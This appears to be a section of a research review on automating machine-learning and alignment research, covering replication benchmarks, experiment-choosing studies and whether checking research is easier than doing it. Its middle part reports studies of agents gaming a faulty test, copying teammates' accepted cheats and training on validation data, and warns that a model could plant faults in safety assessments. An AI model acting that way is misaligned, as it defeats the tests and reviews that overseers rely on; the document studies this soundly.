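Models are much less reliable at this harder task. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four agents 100 recent machine-learning papers and a specific result to reproduce from each:

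| What the original researchers had released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

The agents usually stopped early, and failed attempts used 29% of their computing budget on average. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. None of the four models was among the strongest available, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had difficulty with replication in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), with an hour on one graphics processor. People often fail too. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort in which researchers reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the original code.

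Agents sometimes catch other people's mistakes without being asked. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes research agents that reported faults in their operator's code instead of exploiting them. One noticed that a step in the operator's method gave invalid numbers at a particular starting point, and documented the fix.

### Choosing experiments well

Models have had more success at deciding which experiment to run next. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* on eight open-ended problems, in areas such as selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The tested model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model can audit code.

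The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem. Their main measure is:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs ÷ computing time the model needs to reach the same score

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and cost about one-thirtieth as much as the experts. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

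The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. Training the same model twice can give slightly different scores because training involves random choices. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different random choices, so it could more easily mistake a chance improvement for a real one.

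The most common violation was training on the validation data, which the models could see but were supposed to use only to measure progress. It accounted for 33% of invalid submissions, though an AI auditor found no violations in the final submissions of the newest models.

The problems also came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The sample was too small for the drop to be statistically significant, and the experts had not tried this harder version.

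A smaller study was less favourable to the models. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose and rank experiments based on seven recent papers, then tried to run all 415 proposals. The models' top-ranked experiments were better than random picks, but not demonstrably better than the ones they had written down first.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

When many agents work on the same project, one agent's bad solution can become an example for the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade tricks such as recognising the test's input and returning the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway, or stop and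 report the problem.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

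An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected solution. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% did if it was labeled "accepted".

Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. The experiments were limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every problem had the same kind of faulty test. The difference between companies' models may not hold elsewhere, because in another study Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

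In mathematical research, an automatic checker accepted false proofs, which then spread through a library shared by AI agents, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. A flawed evaluation script in alignment research could spread the same way if later projects reuse it because it once passed review.

### Is checking research easier than doing it?

In 2022, OpenAI published *Our approach to alignment research*, its plan for using AI to align more capable AI. It argued that "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI assistance, so people could concentrate on reviewing what AI systems produced. Jan Leike, who worked on the plan, defended it later that year in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He stressed that the goal was modest, because people would only have to align a system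 that could make more progress than they could, rather than solve every alignment problem themselves. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* replied that evaluating alignment research was still difficult.

The results on code support OpenAI's claim when the checker knows exactly what to look for. A proof of concept can confirm in seconds a vulnerability that took days to find. In the *RECLAIM* experiment, agents reproduced few papers, but another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged fairly well whether they had succeeded, matching human graders' verdicts with an F1 of 82%. It could read the logs and had a target number to compare the results with.

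The claim has much less support when the checker has to notice an unknown fault. In *VIBEPASS*, the model that was best at writing correct programs could demonstrate fewer than half of the faults in incorrect ones. When Paina and colleagues had ten models search whole codebases, the best found only 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. Most of the models' other findings were real bugs, but they tended to be local mistakes such as wrong arithmetic. The leak in the bluffing experiment is harder to spot because each line of code is fine on its own.

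AI assistance doesn't reliably improve code review. CriticGPT helped contractors find more bugs, but GPT-4's reviews didn't help the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment. A second model may also miss the same faults as the first, and a repair can overfit to the checks the researchers wrote.

### Which parts have checkable answers

Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that alignment research is much easier to evaluate when people can check it with experiments or formal methods such as proofs. Carlsmith is most optimistic about this kind of work. AI could do a huge amount of it, which could then help people automate the rest safely. Conceptual research, such as working out what it would mean for a system to be aligned, is harder to check.

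The best evidence for the optimistic part comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems that public benchmarks already measured, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a model. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used for development. The result on the extra benchmark makes leaked test questions a less likely explanation, because a model that had only memorised those questions would do badly on new ones.

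In an earlier project, Anthropic's agents worked on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But Anthropic acknowledges that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

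Those choices are often the hardest part. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, groups the design of benchmarks with conceptual research, even though researchers usually do it alongside their experiments. Most alignment projects therefore mix questions that a check can settle with questions that it can't:

| Task | What a check can settle | What remains a judgement |
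|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | Whether it gives the same results in less time | Very little |
| Reproducing a result | Whether the numbers match | Whether the original experiment supports its conclusion |
| Reducing a known failure | Whether scores improve, including on new questions | Whether the benchmark captures the failure |
| Writing an evaluation | Whether the code scores sample answers correctly | Whether it measures the right thing |
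| Choosing a research question | Almost nothing in advance | Whether the answer would matter |

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) similarly says that benchmarks can measure common failures, but that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging". A model that no longer lies on any benchmark may still lie in a situation that none of them covers.

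Human judgement isn't a very reliable standard either. Anthropic asked experienced researchers to choose the better of two proposals for safety research, and built a test from 92 such comparisons. Although it looked for cases where people agreed, it estimates that another researcher would agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that these weaknesses could together produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. An untrustworthy model could also introduce faults deliberately, which would make an assessment even harder to trust. A comment under *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that developers can measure an AI's capabilities by results such as revenue, and try again after a failure. But alignment depends on fallible human judgement,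 and a serious failure might not leave a second chance.

The case for delegation is therefore strongest for code whose results people can test on new data, and weakest for the evaluations that define success. People need time to stay responsible for those evaluations. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday, researchers who only checked agents' work would have about two and a half hours for every eight hours an agent spent. That may be plenty for a faster training script with good tests, but a reviewer of a new safety evaluation might need much of that time just to read the data and notice that it contains five versions of every question.
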